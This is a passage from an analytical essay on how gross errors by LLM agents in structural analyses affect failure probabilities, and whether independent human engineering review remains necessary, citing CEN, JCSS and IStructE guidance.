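The targets in the JCSS's *Target Reliability* are also conditional on quality assurance that prevents gross errors, and they do not cover failures due to human error or ignorance.

An error rate counts wrong analyses, and most wrong analyses do not lead to a collapse. Some errors make a structure safer, as when an agent doubles a load. Others are too small to use up the safety margin, or someone finds them before construction. To combine the two numbers, let e be the share of accepted designs with a gross error, P₀ the failure probability without an error and P₁ the failure probability with one. The overall probability is

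P = (1 − e) × P₀ + e × P₁

The next table uses invented figures. The target β is 3.8, and 1% of accepted designs contain a gross error. The result depends on how far the error lowers the true β.

| True β of the designs with an error | Their failure probability | Overall failure probability | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | about 1 in 2,100 | about 1 in 13,000 | 1.06 times |
| 2.5 | about 1 in 160 | about 1 in 7,500 | 1.8 times |
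| 1.0 | about 1 in 6 | about 1 in 600 | 23 times |

The same error rate can therefore have almost no effect on safety or add far more risk than the target allows in total. Benchmarks usually report only how many analyses are wrong. Estimating the effect on safety would also require knowing what share of the wrong analyses pass review, the direction of each error and how much it changes β.

For the same reason, a high β in an agent's report is not evidence that the agent avoided mistakes. The failure probability of 1 in 3,300, calculated from the wrong bracket load, accounts for scatter in the fatigue life but not for the chance that the load is wrong.

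### The case for human review, premise by premise

Together, the rules and the test results suggest the following argument for keeping an engineer in the process:

1. Target failure probabilities assume that checks have removed gross errors.
2. Language models that run toolchains make gross errors at measurable rates.
3. Automatic checks miss some of these errors.
4. A competent engineer who works independently can catch some of the errors that remain.
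5. Therefore, an analysis on which safety depends still needs a check by such an engineer.

The texts from CEN and the JCSS directly support the first premise. But the safety margins may already absorb some mistakes. CEN says that most of its safety factors come from long building experience rather than statistics, and the structures behind that experience presumably contained some undetected errors. CEN also requires designers to make sure that a human error can't cause disproportionate damage.

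This weakens the premise but doesn't refute it, because the experience reflects the kinds of errors people made and how often they made them. An agent may make different errors, and may repeat the same one almost every time, as in the lithium simulations. If an office used one agent for a hundred brackets, such an error could affect nearly all of them.

The second premise could become outdated as models improve. Several of the error rates come from models that their developers have since replaced. But errors would have to become very rare before anyone could drop the check. In the example with a true β of 2.5, errors must affect fewer than about 1 in 850 accepted designs to add less than a tenth to the target failure probability. Supporting such a rate with 95% confidence would take roughly 2,500 correct analyses in a row, by the formula that Pradas-Gómez and colleagues use. Even MecEng ran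 only 1,000 tests per model, and no model passed them all. A model may reach the required rate before anyone can demonstrate it, and the demonstration would hold only for that model and similar tasks.

A second, independent program may check better than a tired engineer, which would weaken the third premise. It can examine every point in a structure equally thoroughly, whereas the Sleipner engineers checked by hand only the places that their software had flagged. The NRC already accepts an alternative calculation as a form of check. This is a good argument for using more programs, but they can still miss errors. Even the best pair of coding and testing agents approved some wrong programs. A second program also needs its own source for the load, such as the drawings, and someone still has to confirm that those are the right drawings.

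The fourth premise, that reviewers catch what automatic checks miss, has the weakest support. The evidence on how often they do is indirect, and it includes cases of experienced people making serious modelling errors themselves. If engineers missed nearly all the errors that the automatic checks miss, their signature would satisfy the rules without making the bracket safer. It would still give clients and courts a person who answers for the work, but that does not show that the engineer finds mistakes.

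Even if all four premises hold, not every analysis needs a second person to check it. For a greenhouse, CEN accepts a check by whoever prepared the design. If an agent prepared it, the engineer who used the agent is the natural person to check it, since IStructE holds that engineer responsible for the result. IStructE's own advice is stricter: a chartered engineer should check any work that a designer issues for review.

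The need for a check also depends on how the engineer uses the result. An agent could compare hundreds of early bracket designs with little risk to anyone, provided that an engineer thoroughly checks the one that goes into production. A mistake in the comparison would mostly cost money, for example by eliminating the best design. Cortis and colleagues still want a competent engineer to review such preliminary work, but ask for independent review only when the stakes are higher.
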